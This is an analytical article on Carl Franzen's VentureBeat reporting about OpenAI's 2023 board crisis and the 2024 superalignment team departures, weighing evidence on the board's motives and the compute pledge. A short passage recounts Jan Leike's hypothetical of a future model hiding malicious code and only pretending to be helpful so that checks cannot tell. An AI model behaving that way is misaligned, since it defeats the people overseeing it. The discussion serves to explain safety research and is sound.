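# Carl Franzen's coverage of OpenAI's November 2023 leadership crisis and safety-team departures

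## Carl Franzen, VentureBeat and OpenAI before November 2023

Carl Franzen is a technology journalist and the executive editor of VentureBeat, a news site for people who choose and run business technology. He covered two upheavals at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. In May 2024 the two heads of the company's long-term AI safety team resigned. Franzen's byline is on VentureBeat's "OpenAI board fires Sam Altman, names new interim CEO" and "OpenAI's former superalignment leader blasts company". Colleagues may have written other VentureBeat articles about the same events.

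Many accounts treat the two episodes as one story, in which people who put safety first lost to those who prioritized commercial releases. To judge that story, readers need some knowledge of what reporting like Franzen's can show and how OpenAI worked before the crisis.

### Franzen and VentureBeat

Franzen came to the OpenAI story as a technology generalist who evidently liked AI tools. On his website, he describes himself as an editor, writer and "AI strategist" focused on science and technology. Before VentureBeat he worked at The Atlantic, The Verge and Popular Science. He also wrote for Talking Points Memo, a political news site, where he investigated the online movement that stopped two American copyright bills, SOPA and PIPA, and the industry money behind it. In July 2017 he wrote for Vice about Google Glass, a smart thermostat and a volunteer effort to archive the music site SoundCloud.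 At VentureBeat he usually covers new AI models, their prices and how companies use them. The VentureBeat piece he features on his site is an essay presenting AI as the sixth great revolution in filmmaking. None of the work he features there concerns AI safety.

In a note welcoming a new managing editor, VentureBeat told readers that Franzen "continues to drive news decision-making", so he is partly responsible for which stories the site covers, including those his colleagues write.

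VentureBeat, which dates from 2006, once described itself as helping business leaders make decisions and keep up with breaking news. More recently it has defined its audience as technology leaders in mid-sized companies: IT directors, product managers, data scientists and security staff. During a crisis at OpenAI, these readers presumably had practical questions, such as who was now in charge and whether the service they were paying for would keep running. They probably also wanted to know why the directors had acted, but less urgently.

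The article on Altman's dismissal is fairly typical of how VentureBeat handles breaking news. The site assembled it on 17 November 2023 from OpenAI's blog post, posts on X by Altman, his brother and others, and an email in which an OpenAI spokesperson ruled out one possible reason for the dismissal. Only the email was not already public. The article did not quote unnamed insiders or internal documents. Quick reports like this often also draw on other outlets' coverage.

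Such an article can establish that a company made an announcement, when it did so and in what words. VentureBeat printed OpenAI's blog post in full, so readers can check the summary against the original. In the post, the directors wrote that new leadership was necessary "as we move forward" and gave no purpose for the change. VentureBeat's paraphrase made a small slip by adding one, "to maintain focus on OpenAI's mission", which was only a guess at that stage, though a natural one. Reporters working quickly from one side's statement have little to check it against, and they can easily present that side's framing, or their own reading of it, as fact.

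Inside sources can help a reporter answer questions that public statements cannot settle. Half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's long-term safety team told Fortune (2024) that the company had not given the team the computing power it promised. But readers cannot question unnamed sources or learn what grievances they hold, and people close to one team may share a point of view or have heard the same thing from the same colleague. Their agreement is good evidence of what the team received, but weaker evidence of why it did not receive what was promised.

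In the note about the managing editor, VentureBeat's management has since argued that being "a secondary source" is no longer enough when companies can publish directly. Its remedy is to survey VentureBeat's own readers, which should produce new facts about what businesses buy but few about what happens inside an AI laboratory.

### OpenAI's aims and the fears behind them

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. That definition is imprecise, and money has affected how people interpret it. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025), OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft, may have agreed to define AGI in their contract as a product that generates $100 billion in profits.

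Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as its makers or users intend. It is difficult because training rewards whatever the trainers measure. A chatbot rewarded for people's approval, for example, may learn to flatter them when it should correct them. People can often spot such a fault in a system of modest ability and train it away. This works less well once the system is much more capable than the people checking it, because they can no longer tell a good answer from a merely convincing one. OpenAI uses the term "superalignment" for the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. Fortune (2024) called the term a euphemism for making sure that humans keep control.

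Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. OpenAI itself had warned of this risk four months before November 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it wrote that superintelligence could bring "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and might arrive within the decade. In the same announcement, OpenAI created a superalignment team, pledged it computing power and gave it four years to solve the problem.

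Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team jointly with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike said openly in 2023 that he did not know how to align a vastly superior intelligence. He thought it was more tractable to align the next generation of models, then repeat the process with each one after that. Sutskever, unlike Leike, also sat on the company's board, so he had a direct part in both the leadership crisis and the safety-team departures. This is one reason people so readily treat the two as connected.

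### The company on 16 November 2023

Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, they had also considered a government project and an ordinary start-up, and rejected the start-up because they did not want one profit-seeking company to control superintelligence. They hoped to raise $1 billion, but training large models turned out to cost far more, so in 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money. The new investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, according to Axios' *Sam Altman ousted as CEO of ChatGPT parent OpenAI in surprise move* (2023).

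Fortune (2023) reviewed a map of the corporate structure from late 2022, which showed that the nonprofit still had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, including Microsoft. Microsoft had by then committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board, which it did not seem to mind. On 10 November 2023 its president, Brad Smith, told a conference in Paris that customers should have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit than from a company controlled by one person, a reference to Meta (The Economist, *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*).

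The nonprofit's board had six directors on 16 November. Three worked for the company:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president of the company and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist

The other three were outsiders:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

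The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out that a six-member board was unusually small for a company with a reported value of $80 billion. Several senior members had left in the preceding years, often citing conflicts of interest. One was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who stepped down in March 2023. In Platformer's view, his exit tilted the board away from business interests. Platformer also noted that Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and funded early research on the dangers of AI.

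Sutskever and the three outsiders could dismiss Altman because nobody outside the board had a vote. The rules are in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and bylaws, which are included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general. The nonprofit has no stock and therefore no shareholders. Under the bylaws, its only members are the directors, and only members may elect or remove a director, "with or without cause". A meeting normally requires at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or email. Members can also act without a meeting or notice if enough of them sign a written consent.

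Removing Altman and Brockman from the six-member board by written consent required a majority of four, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all had to sign. Those four then made up the whole board, with authority over everything the nonprofit controlled, including the choice of chief executive. OpenAI may have amended these bylaws between 2017 and 2023, but reporting from the week of the crisis agrees on the main point. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2023) also traced the four directors' power to the nonprofit's control of the business.

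In an ordinary company, directors answer to shareholders, who can vote them out. OpenAI's directors instead owed their duty to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, as the law-blog article *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explains. They could make a decision that cost investors a great deal of money if they believed it served that purpose. Altman had presented the board's power as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, in an interview that Guest and Meaker (2023) later recalled in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

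The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but investors and employees could make a dismissal hard to sustain. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, that investors had little formal say in OpenAI's governance but "a lot to say because they provide the capital". Microsoft also supplied the computers on which OpenAI's models ran and could in principle withhold them, and employees could leave. None of these pressures appears in the bylaws, and a board that looked only at its legal position could easily have underrated them.

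This arrangement ended on 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to pursue a stated mission alongside profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation still controls the business and held 26 percent of its shares at the time of the change, slightly less than Microsoft. Dismissing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the business's nonemployee directors, rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to court documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026).

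### The safety-versus-product account

The safety-versus-product account explains OpenAI's conflicts as a struggle between people who put safety first and people who put commercial releases first. Writing about another safety researcher's departure, Fortune (2025) still described Altman's brief removal as one of several scandals that "appeared to stem from internal disagreements over AI safety", though the word "appeared" makes this a tentative claim about the cause.

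The account is plausible on its face, but it combines several claims that need different evidence. OpenAI had told the public that its product might one day lead to human extinction, and it was selling early versions of it as fast as it could. Platformer cited a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 less because it was confident the chatbot would benefit society than because it feared that a rival, Anthropic, was about to release its own. But a tension between a company's purposes does not explain any particular decision.

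One claim is that OpenAI's leaders and its safety researchers persistently disagreed about priorities. Budgets, internal messages from the time, records of products released over researchers' objections and first-hand testimony from named witnesses would all support it. Fortune (2024) reported such testimony from Leike, who publicly criticized the company when he resigned, and it carries more weight than any outsider's inference. Proof that the researchers generally got the resources and delays they asked for would count against the claim.

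Another claim is that this disagreement caused the board to dismiss Altman. The evidence for this has to come from the four directors who made the decision, either from what they wrote to each other beforehand or from what they later said about their reasons, preferably under oath. Statements by other executives, however emphatic, are weaker evidence, because an executive who took no part in the decision knows the reasons only second hand and has customers and staff to reassure. A quarrel in May 2024 also cannot show why the directors acted in November 2023, since relations may have soured in between, possibly because of the dismissal itself.

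The main alternative to the safety explanation is that the directors could no longer supervise their chief executive. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* favours this reading, and the board's complaint about Altman's candour fits it. The two explanations overlap if Altman misled the directors about safety reviews, because the failure of supervision was then also a dispute about safety. The safety explanation is much weaker if he misled them only about his business affairs.

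Even that distinction can be unclear. Altman was seeking billions of dollars for a new company to make AI chips, and Platformer argued that such a venture conflicted with OpenAI's mission because it might speed up AI development considerably. If safety is defined loosely enough, almost any complaint against the head of an AI company becomes a complaint about safety, and no evidence could count against the safety-versus-product account. A fairer test is whether the directors would still have dismissed Altman for the same conduct in a matter unrelated to safety or the pace of releases. If so, the account does not explain the dismissal, even if it describes the company accurately.

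## Altman's removal and return in November 2023

### The dismissal

On Thursday 16 November, Altman spoke at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco, then went to a warehouse in Oakland to discuss generative AI with artists. That night Sutskever texted him asking to talk at noon on Friday. When Altman joined the video call, every director except Brockman was there. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and would announce it very soon. Brockman posted this account on X on Friday evening. He was not on the call, so he presumably heard about it from Altman.

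OpenAI's announcement said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. The company made its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. VentureBeat, citing Forbes reports, said Microsoft learned of the removal one minute before the press release went out, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Reid Hoffman had no advance notice.

In his VentureBeat article that day, Franzen used the word "safety" only to describe Murati's job. He mentioned that OpenAI had drawn criticism over transparency and ethics as it rapidly expanded what its models could do, but he did not connect this with the board's decision. He also noted that the dismissal came soon after DevDay, the developer conference where OpenAI had introduced customizable versions of ChatGPT. He offered no theory about a link between the two events, and no one could responsibly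 have claimed one that Friday. Within three days, unnamed sources were telling Bloomberg that a dispute over commercial releases had come to a head at the conference.

Franzen incorrectly wrote that Altman had been chief executive for eight years. Altman started as co-chairman and became chief executive in 2019. The article is accurate about Brockman. OpenAI had announced that Brockman would step down as chairman but stay on as president, and he quit at 4:09 p.m. Pacific time. In a message to staff, which Axios quoted, he gave "today's news" as the reason.

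### The weekend and VentureBeat's timeline

An effort to reverse the decision began almost at once. On Saturday OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that the company was optimistic about Altman's return, and staff, including Murati, posted heart emojis in support of him. On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices. The talks stalled over who would sit on the future board.

That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. VentureBeat's report on the appointment drew heavily on The Information, a technology news site. Altman had reportedly asked the directors to resign and absolve him of wrongdoing, while they had approached at least two well-known technology executives about his old job. VentureBeat noted that the board still had not explained what Altman had failed to be candid about. Just before midnight Microsoft's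 chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, and VentureBeat added the news at the top of its report.

VentureBeat then collected these events in a timeline, "Inside OpenAI's chaotic weekend". Franzen probably did not write it. The file name of its illustration contains the handle "nuneybits", which suggests that Michael Nuñez, VentureBeat's editorial director, did. Most of the timeline's fourteen entries come from other outlets or from posts on X. Only one concerns safety, a CNN report that tension between Altman's aggressive approach to AI development and the board's more cautious stance may have been a significant factor in his dismissal. The other entries cover who knew about the dismissal, who resigned and who might come back.

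The timeline ends with the theory that in technology companies "the quest for power and fortune governs all", but its entries give little support to this as an explanation of Altman's dismissal. Three of the four directors who acted against him were independent and, according to Friday's announcement, held no equity in OpenAI. Power is a more plausible motive than fortune, since the talks broke down over board seats, but those talks were about reversing the dismissal and began after the directors had made their decision.

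The timeline's introduction also wrongly says that the board "removed president Greg Brockman". The board removed him as chairman and as a director, but he resigned as president, as the timeline's own entry for Friday afternoon says. Franzen's article and the report on Shear both get this right. The mistake matters a little because it suggests the directors purged two executives, when they had publicly asked Brockman to stay.

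The other statement is that by Sunday evening "it was clear that Altman's tenure at OpenAI was over", but he was back within two days. Altman seems to have thought much the same at the time. He later wrote that when he decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft, it was clearly the best path for him and his team. VentureBeat's report on Shear avoided the problem by treating that attempt to reinstate Altman as having failed, which was true and did not rule out another.

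Outlets that had sources inside OpenAI, or relied on outlets that did, gave safety much more prominence. OPB's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023) attributed the dismissal to an "apparent rift" over how to balance AI safety against the push to release powerful new tools. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg's sources, reported a disagreement between Altman and Sutskever over how fast to commercialize AI and how to reduce possible harm to the public. The Atlantic, which spoke to ten current and former employees, presented the dismissal as the climax of a struggle between colleagues who wanted rapid commercial growth and those who feared that AI might threaten humanity.

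These reports are good evidence that people at OpenAI disagreed about priorities, but weaker evidence of what the four directors had discussed in private. VentureBeat gave its readers less information about the company, but it also made fewer claims about the board's motives, except in the last paragraph of its timeline.

### The staff letter and Altman's return

Employees made the board's position untenable on Monday 20 November by threatening, in an open letter, to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision. Fortune counted more than 500 signatories among about 700 employees. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories accused the board of jeopardizing OpenAI's mission and alleged that the directors had told managers the company's destruction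 could be consistent with that mission.

Sutskever also signed the letter. He wrote on X that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. Until then, the press had generally described him as the leader of the revolt against Altman, and VentureBeat's report on Shear called him "the alleged coup ringleader". After he changed sides, only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still holding out.

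The 747 signatures are weak evidence that staff valued products over safety. The staff knew no more than the public about the board's reasons, and many presumably feared for their jobs and the value of their shares. A researcher who worried a great deal about dangerous AI could also have signed, believing that moving the whole workforce to Microsoft would make nothing safer.

OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return at 10:03 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 21 November. VentureBeat's report, which survives as a repost in AIPressRoom's *Sam Altman will return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), gives the day as Wednesday, but the post it reproduces is time-stamped 6:03 a.m. on 22 November, evidently in Greenwich time, when it was still Tuesday night in California. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US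 treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, a member of the previous board who had joined in dismissing Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

VentureBeat observed that nobody had disclosed the reasons for the return or shown that the original problem was resolved. It also asked whether businesses would keep building on OpenAI's platform. A late update cited The Information's report that, as conditions of the deal, Altman and Brockman would give up their board seats and Altman had agreed to an internal investigation of the conduct that led the board to remove him.

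On Wednesday VentureBeat published a podcast with Nuñez and a written summary of it, finally making safety a main topic. The summary traced the distrust of Altman partly to his criticism of Toner over an academic paper she had published in October, in which she praised Anthropic for prioritizing safety more than OpenAI did. According to the summary, this episode and "several other events" turned the board against him. A few lines later, it warned that OpenAI might now be less "safe for the enterprise", using "safe" in a different sense. Toner's paper was about the conduct of companies building a possibly dangerous technology, whereas business customers want a supplier that will not suddenly collapse.

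The crisis formally ended on Wednesday 29 November, when Altman and Taylor published their messages to staff. Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will. Murati returned to her role as chief technology officer, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, as Fortune (2023) reported. The next day, VentureBeat published an article headlined "OpenAI's boardroom drama is over… and has just begun".

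### Why the directors acted

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, was the first to deny that safety was the cause of Altman's removal. In a memo to staff on 18 November, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023), he wrote that the dismissal did not result from malfeasance or from anything to do with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Lightcap was not a director, and he was writing to a frightened workforce. His wording also leaves open the possibility that the company's safety practices were sound but Altman had described them inaccurately to the directors.

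Shear was better placed to know, since the same directors had just hired him. He wrote on X on 20 November that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A person with direct knowledge of the board's thinking told The Irish Times (2023) that there had been no one big problem, but that the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them.

The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, reached a similar conclusion. According to a summary the company published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them and him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. WilmerHale had access to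 the directors and to internal documents, so its finding deserves more weight than Lightcap's memo. But OpenAI released only the summary, and outsiders cannot check which incidents the lawyers examined or how they decided that a complaint was about trust rather than safety.

Toner described some of those incidents in a podcast interview in May 2024. Her account is first-hand, as she was one of the four people who made the decision, but she also lost her seat because of it. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Taylor replied that he was disappointed she was still revisiting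 these matters, and pointed to WilmerHale's findings.

Toner's complaints differ in how much they concern safety. Her complaint about the investment fund is about disclosure, and a director of any company would have objected. The launch of ChatGPT relates to the pace of releases, but she objected that nobody had told the board. The dispute over her paper began with an opinion about safety and became, by her account, a case of lying about colleagues. Only her complaint about safety processes concerns both safety and honesty with the board.

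Later reporting has the most to add about that complaint. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal drew on insider accounts for *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about Altman, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt on the dismissal. In Hagey's account, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious features of GPT-4, the model OpenAI was about to release. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the panel had approved it, and that a director heard about the test from an employee, not from Altman.

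If this is right, it is hard to separate trust from safety as cleanly as WilmerHale's summary does. The directors could not test GPT-4 themselves. They relied on the panel to review it and on Altman to report the panel's decisions, so a false report from him would have prevented them from overseeing safety, even if no one had argued that safety should matter less. This could be called a loss of trust, as the law firm did, but it would also have been a failure of the main way the nonprofit's board could know whether a product was safe to release.

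Sutskever's complaints were similarly mixed. In autumn 2023 he compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary, and sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (April 2026), the first item on his list of Altman's habits was "Lying". He alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about internal safety protocols. Toner and McCauley thought the memos confirmed concerns they already had.

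In October 2025 Sutskever testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so DevDay was probably no more than a last irritation. He also said that much of his material came from Murati and conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge. His memos are therefore strong evidence of what the directors believed when they acted, but much weaker evidence that every incident happened as he described.

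Murati's role may also explain the silence VentureBeat noted that Sunday. According to Hagey, the directors had been counting on her support, and they felt unable to give their reasons publicly partly because that would have exposed her as the main source. The blogger Zvi objected in *OpenAI #12* that this does not explain why they could not talk frankly to Murati herself. He still concluded that, if Hagey's facts are right, any responsible board would have voted to remove Altman. WilmerHale thought removal was permissible but not required. The two judgments differ mostly over how much deception a board should tolerate from a successful chief executive, and people who agree about AI safety could still disagree about that.

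The board also received complaints with no obvious connection to safety. The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that a few senior managers had taken concerns about Altman to the board that autumn, and that employees accused him of being psychologically abusive and creating chaos.

The breadth of the directors' complaints suggests that they might well have dismissed Altman for the same conduct in a matter unrelated to safety or the pace of releases. The investment fund and the treatment of staff also counted against him. No director has described a particular product that the board wanted to delay and Altman insisted on releasing, so the claim that the board fired him for moving too fast has little direct support. The evidence is much stronger that the directors stopped believing him, and that some of what they thought he had misreported was about safety.

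The directors' fears about AI probably also affected how much dishonesty they would tolerate. Sutskever told another director that he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button". He also testified that, in the days after the dismissal, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic under Anthropic's leaders. This shows whom they were willing to trust with the company, but not why they removed Altman. A director who expected OpenAI to build something as dangerous as the company had described in its own announcements had reason to demand unusual honesty from the person in charge, even without wanting to hold back any release.

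## The departures of Sutskever and Leike and the end of the superalignment team

Sutskever lost his board seat in November 2023 but formally remained at OpenAI for another six months. On 14 May 2024 the company announced that he was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would replace him as chief scientist. Shortly afterwards Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, wrote on X, "I resigned". Neither of them mentioned a dispute about safety.

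### VentureBeat's article of 15 May

The next day VentureBeat published "Is OpenAI's superalignment team dead in the water after two key departures?" Franzen probably wrote it, since its illustration's file name contains "cfr0z3n", a handle that also appears on his author page. As in November, the facts came from public posts. The article described Leike's move from Google's DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021 and quoted a December 2022 post in which he said he was "optimistic about our alignment approach".

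VentureBeat got the timing of Leike's resignation roughly right. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Jeremy Kahn's (2024) investigation for Fortune, put it on Friday 17 May. But Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates the words "I resigned" to 15 May and only Leike's explanation to 17 May. VentureBeat's "yesterday" differs from Popular Science's date for the resignation by a few hours at most, presumably because of time zones.

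The article's explanation of alignment is weaker. VentureBeat wrote that developers align models with techniques "such as reinforcement learning and proximal policy optimization", although the second is one form of the first. It then described superalignment as "a more intensive effort" for more powerful models, as if OpenAI only needed to do more of the same. But in the announcement that the article quotes at length, OpenAI argued that current methods would fail once people could no longer check a model's answers, so it needed new ones.

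In a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leike had given the example of malicious code hidden in a program. GPT-4 was not capable enough to get such code past a reviewer, he said, but a later model might be. A helpful model and one that only pretended to be helpful would then look the same whenever anyone checked.

According to OpenAI, the team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The plan made little sense without that computing power, so VentureBeat was right to ask whether OpenAI would still devote the promised 20 percent of its compute to superalignment or redirect it. The site said it had asked OpenAI about the team's future, but the article includes no answer.

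VentureBeat suggested that the departures happened because Altman and others at OpenAI worried less about existential risk than Sutskever did, "and so perhaps the less concerned faction won out". It attributed this account to "observers" but did not name or quote any. It also called Sutskever a "doomer" on the basis of "ample reporting" and his own earlier statements, without citing either. Fortune's coverage that day reproduced a post by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. Marcus had no inside knowledge either, but readers could see who was making the criticism.

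VentureBeat was right to include "perhaps", because Sutskever's past statements could show what he feared but not what Altman feared, or that a difference between them had made Sutskever leave. A commenter under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a running summary on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, gave a simpler explanation for his exit, which was that he had tried to remove Altman and Altman was still in charge. That did not explain why Leike had left too. The summary itself initially stated only that the reasons were unclear, which was as much as anyone outside the company could know on 15 May.

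### What OpenAI had promised

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike explained to 80,000 Hours that "secured" covered the compute OpenAI could already use and what it had ordered, so the pledge was a share of a fixed amount. VentureBeat took it to mean that the superalignment team would occupy 20 percent of OpenAI's chips, even as the company acquired more.

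Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge would then be worth 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI later held 500 units, those 20 would be 4 percent of the total, but on VentureBeat's reading the team would be entitled to 100.

VentureBeat's reading was common. Lawfare later described the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, and even Leike's interviewer at 80,000 Hours introduced it that way. A listener had written in to object that a fifth of the 2023 total might soon look small. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment, and that the increase was much more than threefold.

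He also said that the compute was for solving the problem and would not necessarily go to his own team. Another team might use most of it to scale up a method his researchers had developed. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, since the company said it expected "many teams to contribute".

The schedule was unclear even inside the company. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore have given the team far less than its researchers expected and still argued that it was on schedule.

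### Leike's thread and OpenAI's replies

Leike posted his reasons on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and the effects on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Most outlets quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

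Franzen covered the thread for VentureBeat in "OpenAI's former superalignment leader blasts company". Leike had run the team, so his criticism was much better evidence than the suppositions of observers two days earlier. He knew how much compute his researchers had requested and received, and he had argued with OpenAI's leaders about priorities himself.

He may also have taken a financial risk by speaking. Kahn reported that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it. But employees could not have been sure that OpenAI wouldn't use it, and the provision makes it hard to interpret the silence or politeness of others who left.

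In his thread, Leike gave no figures for compute and named no product that OpenAI had released over safety objections. Heads of research teams usually think their teams deserve more resources, and Leike may not have seen how strong the competing requests were. The dispute over resources also doesn't show that Altman feared extinction less than Sutskever did, because someone just as afraid might believe that testing current models teaches more than research on systems nobody has built. Leike did not discuss the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman, so his thread is evidence about OpenAI's priorities and only indirectly about the dismissal.

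Altman conceded on X that day that Leike was right about how much work remained, and said OpenAI would do it. He and Brockman published a longer reply on Saturday, and a technology forum preserved both replies in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. In the longer one, Altman and Brockman cited OpenAI's early calls for international governance of AGI, its work on making GPT-4 safe to release and its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for matching safety work to the risks of each new model. They accepted that meeting their safety standard might delay future releases. They did not mention the 20 percent pledge or dispute that Leike's team had lacked compute.

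Kahn interpreted Altman and Brockman's answer as a move away from theoretical work on future systems and towards testing models already in development. They did mostly emphasize testing, but they also promised research on "different timescales". They listed scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people check other AI, among the problems they still had to solve. It had been one of the superalignment team's main lines of research.

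Sutskever's farewell was also favourable to the company. Fortune reported that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. His statement is hard to take entirely at face value, because he had accused Altman of lying the previous autumn. Still, Fortune noted in January 2025 that he had not publicly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety, so he can't be counted as a second source for Leike's complaint.

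OpenAI confirmed on 17 May that it no longer had a superalignment team. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams, a change that had begun "weeks ago". Kahn reports that OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, about the change only after Leike had resigned. Both accounts can be true if managers planned the change before announcing it. In that case, the team's break-up may have been one of Leike's reasons for leaving, and VentureBeat's headline would have partly reversed cause and effect.

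Moving safety researchers into other teams does not necessarily reduce safety work, and it might bring them closer to the people who build the models. But it left no team whose leaders could demand the promised compute, and it made it even harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI kept its pledge.

### Where the compute went missing

In an investigation published on 21 May, Kahn explained how the team ran short of compute. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. Six anonymous sources said that the superalignment team's regular budget was far below the promised share and that executives routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a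 weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Whether OpenAI strictly broke its promise depends on the schedule for supplying the compute. If OpenAI had spread it evenly over four years, the team would have received only about 4 of the 20 units in the invented example during its roughly ten months of existence. The sources' statement that the team never received anything close to 20 percent is therefore less damning than it sounds. The rejected requests are more damaging. Leike had told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that, with a good plan, he could make a strong case for much more compute than OpenAI had pledged, but less than a year later he was struggling to get enough for research already under way.

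Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute became worse after the November fight between Altman and the board. One disagreed, saying the team had faced the same trouble from the start. People familiar with the team also told Kahn that Sutskever had no access to its work after Thanksgiving, despite other reports that he was leading it remotely, and that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute.

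If most sources are right, the failed attempt to remove Altman helped to weaken the superalignment team. Leike's resignation would then be partly a consequence of the November crisis, and it would be a mistake to assume that the board had acted for the reasons he later complained about. The one dissenting source is a reason for caution, since a shortage that began in July 2023 would suggest that the disagreement about priorities started before the crisis.

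This reporting lends some support to VentureBeat's suggestion about factions, but only as a description of the outcome, since people who wanted more compute for long-term safety research did lose. The factions were less clearly divided than the article implied. Murati took part in refusing compute to Sutskever's team, but Sutskever testified that she had also supplied much of his material against Altman.

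### Departures and new safety bodies

Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 to continue his alignment research, and in June Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in the same period. Altman was a member until that September, when it became an independent committee of the board.

More safety researchers followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned because he lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. They included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, a co-founder who had apparently taken over Leike's work in May. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left in October, and Lilian Weng, a head of safety research, left in November. They did not necessarily all share Leike's reasons for leaving. Schulman wrote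 that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research.

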